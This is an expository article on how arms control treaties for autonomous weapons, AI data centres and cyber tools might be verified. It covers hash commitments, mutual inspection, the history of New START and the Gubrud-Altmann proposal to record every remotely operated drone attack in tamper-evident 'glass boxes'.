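# Secure records and mutual verification in arms control for autonomous weapons and other digital systems

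## Treaty verification and the difficulty of inspecting software

Secure records are stored accounts of events, protected so that anyone who checks them later can detect a change. They have been proposed as a way to verify arms control treaties that limit what software does. Such limits are hard to verify because a drone that breaks a rule against attacking without a human operator may look exactly like one that follows it, whereas a satellite can photograph a prohibited missile. Each state would log what its weapons or computers did, deposit short codes that would reveal any later change to the logs, and open selected logs to outsiders some months later. The state whose weapons, sites or computers are checked is the host, and the state or international body that checks them is the monitor. A treaty organization, an international body set up by the parties, would hold the codes, inspect equipment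 and request records.

### What verification means

Verification is the process of gathering and analysing information to judge whether a state is keeping its treaty obligations. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a standard handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a research centre in London, defines it in almost those terms. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007), with American, Russian and Chinese members, reached consensus on much the same definition. Satellites, sensors and inspectors supply the information. Governments judge compliance, and the panel held that they do so even when an international body does the checking.

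According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, a verification system needs a reasonable chance, not a certainty, of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. Even weak verification can deter a government from cheating, because the government cannot know how long it would escape notice, though it does little against a state that does not mind getting caught. Weak verification also lets honest states show that they are complying.

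Confidence-building, which includes crisis hotlines, advance notice of military exercises and exchanges of information, is easy to confuse with verification. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) distinguish confidence-building, which lowers risk through openness and cooperation, from arms control, which sets agreed limits. Where no state has accepted a limit, there is no compliance to verify. However, the same information can serve both confidence-building and verification. In *Verification Is Possible*, the physicist and peace researcher Altmann (2024) suggests that states could keep secure records of drone attacks as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

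Enforcement begins once a violation has come to light. The United Nations panel recommended advice and practical help for inadvertent breaches. For deliberate ones, the responses range from requests for clarification to action by the Security Council. Verification cannot replace enforcement, and the panel thought verification would deter nobody unless a finding of violation had clear consequences.

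### Tools for counting objects

Most verification starts with a declaration, in which the host states what it has, how many and where. UNIDIR and VERTIC give the example of a treaty that cuts troops by 10 per cent a year from a declared baseline of 35,000, so the host should have 31,500 the next year. A declaration gives the monitor a definite claim to test, but does not prove that the claim is true.

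A state can check another's compliance with a treaty through national technical means, the satellites, aircraft and listening stations that it owns and runs itself. The term is also a euphemism for intelligence of every kind, which is one reason negotiators have avoided defining it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, write that the SALT I, SALT II and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties relied on such means for verification. Several US-Soviet treaties also forbade each side to interfere with the other's means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on advanced AI, borrows its non-interference language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

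The other main way to check compliance is on-site inspection. Some inspections are scheduled, some happen at short notice or at random, and challenge inspections respond to a specific suspicion. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the later START treaties, the parties also stationed people and equipment permanently at missile factories.

Verification tools work best in combination. The START treaties let each side ask the other to open the roofs of its missile silos for a set time, then use satellites to count the missiles inside and check the number against the declared one. Inspectors can also tell apart objects that look the same if the difference that matters is physical. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as externally identical. The two carried different warhead configurations, so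 inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Inspectors could also X-ray missile canisters at a resolution too coarse to show secret design details.

All these methods rely on a physical trace that the host cannot easily remove and that experts on both sides can measure themselves. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing equivalent for AI systems. Verification is considerably harder for software than for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and were already difficult to monitor. In 2007, the United Nations panel warned that monitors might fail to detect some violations involving such goods, or might see the activity but be unable to confirm that it was illicit.

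### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

Around 40 countries possess armed uncrewed aircraft, by Altmann's count. Nearly all of these aircraft are remotely operated by a person who watches the video, chooses the target and gives the command to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. Both can have the same airframe, missiles and cameras. The only difference may be whether the control software requires a human command to attack, and an inspector cannot determine this by walking round the aircraft.

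An inspector could ask to read the weapon's software, but Altmann expects armed forces to refuse this as much too intrusive. The code that controls an attack also shows how the weapon finds its targets and how an enemy might fool it. Even if the host agreed and the code contained nothing prohibited, technicians could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. This is a more serious obstacle than secrecy. States have often negotiated ways to protect secrets during inspections, such as shrouds over equipment and limits on instruments, but even full access to the software cannot establish what the weapon will run later. Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously.

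A wider ban, covering all armed uncrewed vehicles, would avoid the problem. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and weapon attachment points under the wings. UNIDIR and VERTIC note that a complete prohibition is almost always easier to verify than a limit, because even one banned item is a violation, and that this encouraged the INF negotiators to choose a complete ban. Altmann would prefer a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles for the same reason, but thinks it is unachievable, since too many states own the aircraft and will not give them up soon.

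Lamberth and Scharre are more hopeful about partial measures, such as intrusive inspection, rules on features visible from outside (size, weight, payload or behavior), and restrictions on computing hardware. Rules about size or hardware again give the monitor something to measure, but they no longer match the conduct at issue. A drone's size, for example, does not determine whether a human operator controls every shot.

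Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes a narrower inspection. Inspectors would examine only the subsystems that control the use of force, which the report calls "verification zones", and would check whether AI chips are present and what they are connected to. To detect later tampering, the report proposes keeping a coded fingerprint of the approved software to compare at future visits, and fitting a sensor that picks up the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs, which might reveal a changed program. These ideas make inspection considerably less intrusive, but Mittelsteadt left their technical viability to further research, and comparing fingerprints shows only what is installed on the day of the visit.

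The best-known official assessment, from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), is more pessimistic. Congress set up the Commission to advise on the subject, and its 2021 final report includes a chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, that called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The phrase comes from a recommendation to address that problem, although opponents of a treaty can cite it and the Commission itself opposed a global ban. The Commission thought that binding limits would probably need effective verification, and it urged the US Departments of Defense and Energy to develop technology that could assure other countries that a weapon works as intended without exposing sensitive details. The motives behind claims of unverifiability also deserve some suspicion, since Altmann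 recalls that officials in past internal debates sometimes made such claims to avoid arguing openly against arms control.

The official American view seems to have changed little since. In *Revitalizing Arms Control*, Jenkins (2023), writing as the State Department's under secretary for arms control, predicted that emerging technologies would "confound" attempts at verification, because military uses derived from civilian technology may lack the "fingerprints" that inspectors depend on. For military AI she proposed shared norms, including a political declaration on responsible use, but no verifiable limit. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory but write in their own name, still judged in 2026 that technical verification was unprepared for military AI. That November, Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported expectations that the United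 States would resist talks on a binding treaty, though a refusal to negotiate is weak evidence about what engineers could verify.

### Three things a digital treaty might limit

Autonomous weapons have the longest diplomatic history of the three, with expert talks under a UN weapons convention since 2014. Monitors can also start with a physical vehicle, even if they learn little from its outside.

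Verification has also been proposed for the data centres in which companies and governments train and run the most capable AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements that set out verification or enforcement in detail. Some of them include a compute threshold, the amount of calculation at which the rules begin to apply. The proposed tools include visual and infrared satellites, which can observe a large data centre, as in older arms control, but not what its equipment is calculating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) belongs to a young field of research that tries to supply this missing evidence. It proposes keeping a fixed record of the data that passes in and out of a group of machines, so that a monitor can later test whether the declared work accounts for it.

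Cyber tools, the third subject, are programs that states use to break into, spy on or damage other people's computers. They give a monitor the least to inspect. They need no airfield or special building, anyone with a copy can make another in seconds, and defenders run very similar programs to test their own networks.

### How a short code can fix a record

If inspecting the software in advance does not work, inspectors can check conduct afterwards, but this requires records that the host cannot alter without detection. Four techniques from ordinary computer security provide most of this protection.

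A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A toy version numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, multiplies each letter's number by its position in the word, and adds up the results. The order HOLD gives (8 × 1) + (15 × 2) + (12 × 3) + (4 × 4) = 90. Changing one letter to make HELD lowers the total to 70. A monitor who wrote down 90 on the day of the order will know that HELD is not the word in the original log.

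The toy function is easy to cheat because DOLE also gives 90. Real hash functions mix their input so thoroughly that nobody has published a practical way to find a second file with the same code, or to work out an unknown file from its code. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length, whether a one-line order or an hour of video, into a code of 64 characters. The code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

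Parties who distrust each other can use a hash as a commitment. The host calculates the hash of a record, gives the treaty organization only the hash, and keeps the record. If the organization asks for the record a year later, it runs the same calculation on what it receives, and a match shows that this is the file the host committed to. The host must also add a long random number to the record before hashing and disclose that number when it hands over the record. Otherwise, if a record could contain only "yes" or "no", the organization could hash both words and see which one matched.

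A hash does not show who produced it, but a digital signature links data to a particular secret key. The device or person holding that key uses it to compute a code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code came from that secret key and that the data are unaltered. The signature does not prove that the data are true, because a host that controls the device can use it to sign false data.

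A time stamp attaches a date and time to the data. If it comes from the host's own clock, it is only the host's claim. A signed receipt from the treaty organization is stronger evidence because it shows that the record existed by the time of the receipt. It does not show when the record was created, so a host could still fabricate a record between an event and the deposit of the record's hash.

Logging means recording events as they happen. Attestation is a signed statement by trusted hardware about which software a machine is running. Auditing means examining selected records afterwards to test whether the host kept the rule. Since 2013, Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud have proposed verifying a ban on autonomous weapons mainly by logging and audit, with a secure record of every remotely operated attack. Their scheme would check how a weapon was used without trying to prove what it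 could do. But the host owns the weapon, the recorder and the secret keys, and it has the strongest interest in what the log contains. If the host deposits a hash of a record, a later match proves only that the file has not changed since the deposit. It remains to be settled when a record made by the host counts as verification, meaning evidence that a rival government could use to judge that the treaty is holding.

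## Why rival states let each other check

A rival government can use a host's records as evidence only if it can test them. The host has little reason to allow this unless it gets something in return, usually the same access. In mutual verification, each state accepts checks because the other does, so each is both host and monitor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear facilities, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. A state that admits the agency's inspectors gains no right to send its own anywhere in return. One-sided disclosure also gives a state no such right, because it publishes facts about its forces without asking for anything back. The United States did this in May 2023, when it published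 totals for its nuclear forces although Russia had stopped supplying its own, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). Russia could read the figures without giving anything up, but they did not entitle it to inspect American bases.

When only two states make a treaty, they nearly always check each other. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analysed 99 verification mechanisms from a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University in Sweden. In two-party treaties, the parties did the inspecting under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In larger treaties, they did so under 53 per cent of mechanisms, and international bodies handled the rest. Parties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, may inspect one another's stations. International bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications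 in the data, although they accounted for only 21 per cent of all mechanisms.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, attribute the pattern mainly to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. If the roughly 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft all inspected one another, they would have to arrange inspections between about 780 pairs of countries. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably leave the checking to a treaty organization. Each member's willingness to open its records could still depend on what its rivals opened.

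### How the exchange works in theory

Fujimoto and Benz trace arms control to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that war is not a zero-sum game and that enemies can both gain from the same restraint. But Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that the difficulty of verifying compliance might make an agreement infeasible even between states that agree on the rules.

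A small game shows why rival states let each other check. Two states have agreed to limit a weapon. The table gives invented scores for one state, and the other faces the same scores.

| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the limit** | 3 | 0 |
| **Exceed the limit** | 4 | 1 |

Without checks, a state does better by exceeding the limit whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps to the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival exceeds it. Both states therefore exceed the limit and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept to it. A state that foresees this may refuse to join the agreement.

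Suppose that each side has a probability *p* of detecting a violation early enough to respond, and that it responds by exceeding the limit too. A state that cheats an honest rival scores 1 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3*p*. Honesty scores 3, so cheating scores worse on average once *p* is greater than one third. The exact threshold depends on the invented scores, but the example shows that imperfect detection can be enough to make honesty the better choice against an honest rival. Detection alone does not remove the fear, because a state that is sure its rival is cheating still does better to cheat too. Each side therefore needs regular evidence that the other is complying.

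Each state would most like to inspect its rival without being inspected itself. Suppose a year of inspecting the rival's forces gives a state 3 units of benefit, and a year of being inspected does it 1 unit of harm by exposing secrets and interrupting work. If both allow inspections, each is 2 units better off every year. A state that refuses inspections avoids the 1 unit of harm at first, but once its rival also refuses, it loses the net benefit of 2 units in each remaining year of the treaty. The threat of losing access in return can therefore keep both states open to inspection without an outside enforcer.

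A state can threaten to stop allowing checks if its rival does, but the threat is weak against a rival that cares little about what it would learn from checking, or that expects the treaty to end soon anyway. Carrying out the threat also does not restore the information the retaliating state has lost. It leaves both states without the evidence that made cheating unattractive.

### What New START let each side see

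The last large exchange of this kind was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and brought into force in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers in total, deployed or not.

Every March and September under New START, each side gave the other a database of its forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between these updates, the two sides notified each other of changes, such as a missile going into storage. By 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, an American progress note. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, so the other side could follow it through the data and check the listed identifier against the one on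 the weapon itself.

Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight were for sites with only non-deployed weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warhead numbers on a Type One visit. The host first declared how many reentry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads, were on each deployed missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles themselves. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* adds that the host could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

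The host had to commit to a figure for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose, so any false figure risked exposure. Schemes for secure records use the same order when they require a host to deposit codes for all its records and open only a selection later. Both countries exercised their rights at first, and each used all 18 of its inspections in 2011. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that the United States had grown used to having its deployments "laid bare to the other side".

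The treaty also covered telemetry, the stream of measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. A rival that picks up the signal can learn much about the missile, including how heavy a load it can carry. START I, the 1991 treaty that New START eventually replaced, limited that load. It therefore barred both sides from encrypting telemetry, with some exceptions, and required them to hand over recordings of their flight tests. New START had no such limit and required much less disclosure. The parties exchanged telemetry on equal numbers of launches, up to five a year each. They had to agree on the number annually in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, where they settled practical questions about the treaty.

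Of these measures, telemetry most resembles a log from a weapon, because the host's equipment produces the data and the rival studies them afterward. But the rival could also follow a missile test with its own radars and look for discrepancies. The weak point was the agreement on numbers, because either side could end the exchange by refusing to meet.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans were there to make sure that no banned SS-20 left the factory disguised as a permitted SS-25.

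*Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* (DeLand, 2015) describes the equipment that Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, developed for the gate. Beams across the exit measured the outline of each departing vehicle, and vehicles too small to hold a banned missile could leave without further inspection. Inspectors examined the larger ones and had an X-ray scanner and a device for measuring missile stages. During development, many people doubted that anyone would use such a system. When negotiators did ask for one, the team had six months to demonstrate the concept. DeLand stresses simple hardware and software because both sides have to satisfy themselves that the equipment does its job "and nothing else". A recorder inside a weapon would have to meet the same requirement.

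Gate monitoring was intrusive, but it left most of the factory's traffic alone. It continued at Votkinsk until 2010, first under the INF Treaty and then under START I. New START required less of its parties in several ways, including replacing the resident inspectors with a notice 48 hours before missiles left the plant. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes the treaty's monitoring as less costly and complex than START's. Monitors of autonomous weapons would have no comparable checkpoint, because new software can reach a drone without passing through any gate.

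### How the exchange broke down

The United States and Russia agreed to pause New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, as Liang and Kimball (2026) recount in *New START on the Brink*. The United States says it was ready to receive Russian inspectors again from June 2022. Russia complained that Western travel restrictions put its inspectors at a disadvantage, and in August it refused an American inspection.

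In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russia cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russian officials said they would keep to the numerical limits but stop the data exchanges and consultations. The United States called the suspension legally invalid.

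The United States responded in kind. On 30 March, it withheld its own data update after confirming that Russia would not send one. From 1 June, it also withheld notifications and telemetry and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. The U.S. State Department described these steps as proportionate and reversible, said international law allowed them as a way to bring a state back into compliance, and offered to undo them if Russia resumed compliance. The United States kept to the treaty's limits and continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate 1988 and 1989 agreements.

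Russia did not return. One likely reason is that Russia wanted little that the United States could withhold, as it had not announced an inspection visit since February 2020. The treaty was also due to expire in three years, and Putin's complaints were about the war and other countries' weapons, which renewed access to American bases would not have settled. A single case cannot show which of these reasons mattered, but the first two match the conditions under which the threat should fail.

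The United States lost a good deal of detail about Russia's deployed warheads but could still estimate roughly how many there were. In its report on 2024, the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But Russia was probably close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded that number. Satellites and other national technical means could not supply the missing warhead counts on their own. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, three annual reports in a row failed to confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit. The State Department did not consider the violations a threat to U.S. national security, and it acknowledged that resumed inspections would not have removed all uncertainty.

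If a rival stops cooperating with verification, a state can still learn something through national technical means such as satellites. These would help much less with a treaty on software, because satellites cannot see whether a human operator approved an attack. If one side stopped opening its records, the other would have little other evidence of whether it was complying.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that his offer did not include verification. President Trump called the offer a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that Trump wanted a new treaty instead, and that American officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear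 weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China declined to join disarmament talks at that stage, arguing that the two larger powers should make cuts first.

No verified agreement has replaced the treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that his country would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. This arrangement gives neither side access to the other's arsenal, so each must judge the other's warhead numbers from outside. Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding, but an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said later that month that he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement", according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*. By late September, the Kremlin was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

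On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement included no steps towards limits, although Xi did not repeat the demand that the other two make cuts first. The leaders set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

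### Whether verification needs a rare political moment

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues see the end of New START as part of a longer decline. They sorted 128 arms control agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, called verified compliance, an independent body has access and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only consult one another about concerns. The lowest level has no oversight at all, and it was the largest group, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements. States concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

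The team concludes that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that this moment passed when the optimism after the Soviet collapse faded. The database comes from Uppsala's Alva Myrdal Centre, which publishes a codebook for it, but the team did the analysis in a two-day research sprint in April 2026. Its categories also fit mutual verification poorly. The examples of verified compliance include the INF Treaty and START, under which no independent body did the checking, and SALT, which relied on national technical means. The count gives a minor pact as much weight as START, and one heading wrongly describes the 40 per cent as a share of regulated weapons instead of agreements.

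Verification continued during the decade without new verified agreements. START I inspections ran until the end of 2009, so the two largest nuclear powers had less need of a new system. More fundamentally, the database lists only agreements that states concluded. Testing the claim would also require knowing how often trust and vulnerability coincided without producing a verified treaty.

Individual treaties give the claim some support. In *Trust but Quantify*, another product of the sprint, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using weights they chose themselves. START I scored highest (58.69), followed by New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). All three date from periods when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. New START came almost two decades after the Soviet collapse, which suggests that such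 periods recur. Good relations are not enough, since major powers blocked a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, when Washington and Moscow were on fairly good terms.

Trust may also be the wrong word for what these periods supplied. A state that fully trusted its rival would not need to count the rival's warheads, and Wan, Tefera and colleagues themselves write that the most durable systems arose between adversaries who had everything to lose from undetected cheating. *Trust but Quantify* offers the more convincing explanation that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. This also helps explain why larger treaties tend to have weaker verification. *Who Watches the Watchers*, which uses Meenakshi Neeharika Mangipudi's separate coding of the same 128 agreements, likewise found that inspection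 was concentrated in two-party treaties, while wider ones offered more consultation and less power to inspect.

A state will sometimes accept inspections in exchange for something other than the right to inspect its rivals. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, which had the fourth-highest score at 48.82, Iran accepted inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The other parties did not open their own nuclear sites. The United States later left that deal too.

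Wan, Tefera and colleagues hope that a coalition of willing states could create the right moment for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their model is the treaty on cluster munitions, which 111 states signed after a group of governments left the consensus-bound UN talks. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it. A similar treaty might establish a norm against autonomous weapons, but it could not give those three access to one another's records. An exchange among its members would also be uneven, because a state that carries out hundreds of drone attacks a year would have far more to reveal than one that carries out none.

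## A proposal to record every remotely operated attack

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) set out the scheme for recording attacks in May 2013, a year before the United Nations expert talks on autonomous weapons began. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons, published the paper. Its eight pages cover a whole treaty, and less than two of them deal with the records, which Gubrud and Altmann present as "initial thinking". Altmann's 2024 article adds several details and changes a few, but keeps the design.

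### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

Under the proposed treaty, states' two main obligations would be to give up weapons that can select and engage targets autonomously, and to ensure that an accountable human had selected the target and decided to attack whenever a robotic weapon used force. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann, Gubrud (2014) argued that monitors could verify this human decision for each use of force. The person must be "in the loop", giving the command for each attack. Being only "on the loop", watching the weapon and able to stop it, would not be enough.

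Because the proposal checks conduct instead of capability, a state could install an autonomous mode in all its drones, leave it switched off in every small conflict, and still have spotless records on the first day of a major war. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the most potent autonomous weapons would need long testing under full autonomous control, which a state would struggle to hide on a large scale. They think that records, inspections and investigations together are enough to verify a ban on autonomous weapons meant for use against people and non-strategic military targets. For weapons that could upset the strategic balance, they expect the parties to need stronger measures, but they do not say what these would be.

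### What the console and the weapon record

The operator of an armed drone works at a control console that may be far from the weapon. In Altmann's version, the console records the video and other data that the operator sees, a camera view of the console with the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands that the console receives and issues. It also records the identities of the operator and the commander who is responsible for the attack, who may be the same person. The 2013 paper suggests storing the identity codes in physical keys that their owners must guard at all times and that are required to operate the weapon.

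The most important part of this data covers the period from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call it the primary record of the engagement, and the host keeps it. They admit that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, so they aim for evidence that is hard to forge because several kinds of data would have to agree. For example, if the command log lists an input at a certain second, the camera should show a hand moving at that second, and the operator's screen should show the target that the weapon then hit.

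A separate recorder on the weapon registers each missile launch or gun firing and its time, and stores a hash of the data that the weapon's own systems produced. The weapon keeps the data until the host downloads them. The 2013 paper leaves open whether the recorder would sense the shot independently, receive a signal from the weapon, or do both. The choice affects how much the recorder can prove, because one that relies only on a signal will miss any shot that the weapon's software does not report.

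### From the console to the treaty organization

Once the primary record is finished, the console computes its hash. A device called a glass box stores this hash and the time of the operator's command to attack, which together form the use-of-force identifier. In Altmann's version, the host keeps the full records in "black boxes", and the name "glass box" is a play on that term. Anyone can examine the glass box's hardware and software design, and the box contains codes and times but no video or commands.

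The console immediately sends the identifier over the weapon's ordinary communication link to a second glass box on the weapon. If inspectors later find the identifier there, they know that this weapon was in contact with this console around the time of the attack. They can also check that the command at the console came before the shot, since otherwise it could not have caused the shot.

The hash covers data recorded up to and just after the command, so the identifier reaches the weapon after the operator has ordered the attack, and possibly after the missile has been launched. The identifier therefore documents the order but is not needed to fire the weapon. The glass box would not prevent a weapon in autonomous mode from firing, but the shot would leave a recorded launch time with no matching identifier. An attack that an operator did order could leave the same gap if the enemy jammed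 the link in the seconds after the launch.

Under the 2013 plan, states would register all remotely operated weapons with the treaty organization. Its inspectors would visit periodically, download the contents of the glass boxes, and check that the boxes worked and that nobody had moved or disconnected them. Altmann adds a faster way to collect the codes, in which control stations copy them to a national server and the organization reads them over a secure channel. If inspectors come twice a year, the host state may hold the only copy of the codes for six months, and only the construction of the glass box prevents anyone from replacing them. Daily downloads shorten this to a day.

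Gubrud and Altmann expect that anyone who stole the organization's database would obtain only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be unreadable, but the thief could still read the times. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer suggest that a blockchain might improve the glass boxes. A blockchain is a database that many computers share, so that no single holder can rewrite it unnoticed. It would help against a treaty organization that altered codes in its care, but not against a host that tampered with a record before depositing the hash.

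The organization asks for the records themselves only when they no longer matter to the fighting. Altmann suggests a delay of months, though probably not much more than a year. The host then hands over the original data, and the organization checks them against the stored hash. People outside the host's government then watch the video for the first time and judge whether a person was in control.

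The authors have changed their minds about which attacks the organization should examine. In 2013, they wanted it to request a record only when there was enough evidence to suspect an autonomous attack. Gubrud's 2014 post added a possible quota of random inspections, and by 2024 Altmann gave random selection and challenges equal standing. Random selection is the stronger design because, if the organization may examine only suspicious cases, a host can let a weapon attack autonomously wherever it expects nobody to notice. Altmann suggests that a challenge could be based on a weapon reacting faster than a person could, or on a swarm splitting into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control.

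### Three attacks as the inspectors would see them

Suppose one drone, flown from one console, carries out three attacks in a week. The treaty organization downloads the codes at the end of the month and requests the records in the autumn. The times and codes below are invented, and the table gives only the first four characters of each hash.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator selects target** | 14:02:10 | no entry | 09:15:12 |
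| **Console registers attack command** | 14:02:31 | no entry | 09:15:40 |
| **Weapon registers launch** | 14:02:33 | 16:20:05 | 09:15:42 |
| **Identifier reaches weapon** | 14:02:45 | no entry | 09:15:54 |
| **Hash in both glass boxes** | 7c1e | none | 9a4f |
| **Hash of the record supplied in autumn** | 7c1e | no record | d02b |

Monday's attack passes every check. Both glass boxes contain the same identifier, so the console and the weapon were in contact, and the command came two seconds before the launch. In the autumn, the hash of the record matches the stored one, so the inspectors know that the file is unchanged. They still have to decide from its content whether the operator made a real choice, and they can watch the operator's screen and hands for the 21 seconds between selection and command.

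Comparing the times works only if the two clocks agree. If the weapon's clock were three seconds behind, Monday's launch would appear at 14:02:30, one second before the command, and a compliant attack would look like a violation. Neither Gubrud nor Altmann specifies how accurate the clocks must be or who would set them.

Suppose the drone launched a missile on Tuesday and no console registered a command. Inspectors would notice this as soon as they downloaded the codes, without asking for any video. They would know that no recorded command accounts for the launch, but not that the drone chose the target itself. The command record would also be missing if the console's glass box had malfunctioned, if the host had never registered the console, or if both the link and a record had been lost. The host would have to explain the gap. Suppose instead that there was an identifier with a command time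 of 16:20:09, four seconds after the launch. Someone pressed the button too late for that command to have caused the launch, perhaps to fill the gap in the record.

Wednesday's attack looked normal at the end of the month. By the autumn, somebody had altered one frame of the operator's video, for example to remove a message showing that the computer had already picked the target. The altered file gives a completely different hash, so the organization knows it is not the file the host committed to. The organization cannot tell which frame changed, or whether a forger or a faulty disk changed it. The host can clear itself by producing the original. If it cannot, the organization has evidence that the host failed to preserve a record, which is a lesser charge than carrying out an autonomous attack. A treaty would need a rule for such cases, because otherwise a host with something to hide could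 damage the file and accept the lesser charge.

### Weapons that destroy themselves and weapons that may fire alone

Many drones now explode on their targets, destroying any glass box on board. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then compute and store both its own hash and the weapon's.

This variant is weaker than the main design because both codes come from the console when the drone explodes. With a reusable drone, inspectors compare two devices in two places, and a host would have to tamper with both to cheat. If jamming breaks the link on the final approach, the console also has no data for the last seconds, when a drone might switch to guiding itself. Such weapons are no longer rare. Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones and lose them in great numbers, according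 to Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*. Altmann says researchers still have to work out the rules for self-destroying weapons.

Some weapons would be allowed to fire without a human command, because a ship's crew may have no time to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“*, Altmann (2019) told a subcommittee of the German parliament that a supersonic missile covers five kilometres in about seven seconds. He advised the parliament to define autonomous weapons as the International Committee of the Red Cross does, by whether they can select and attack targets without human intervention. A ban using this definition would have to exempt close-in defences expressly, because many of them have an automatic mode. Altmann's usual example is the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching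 a ship.

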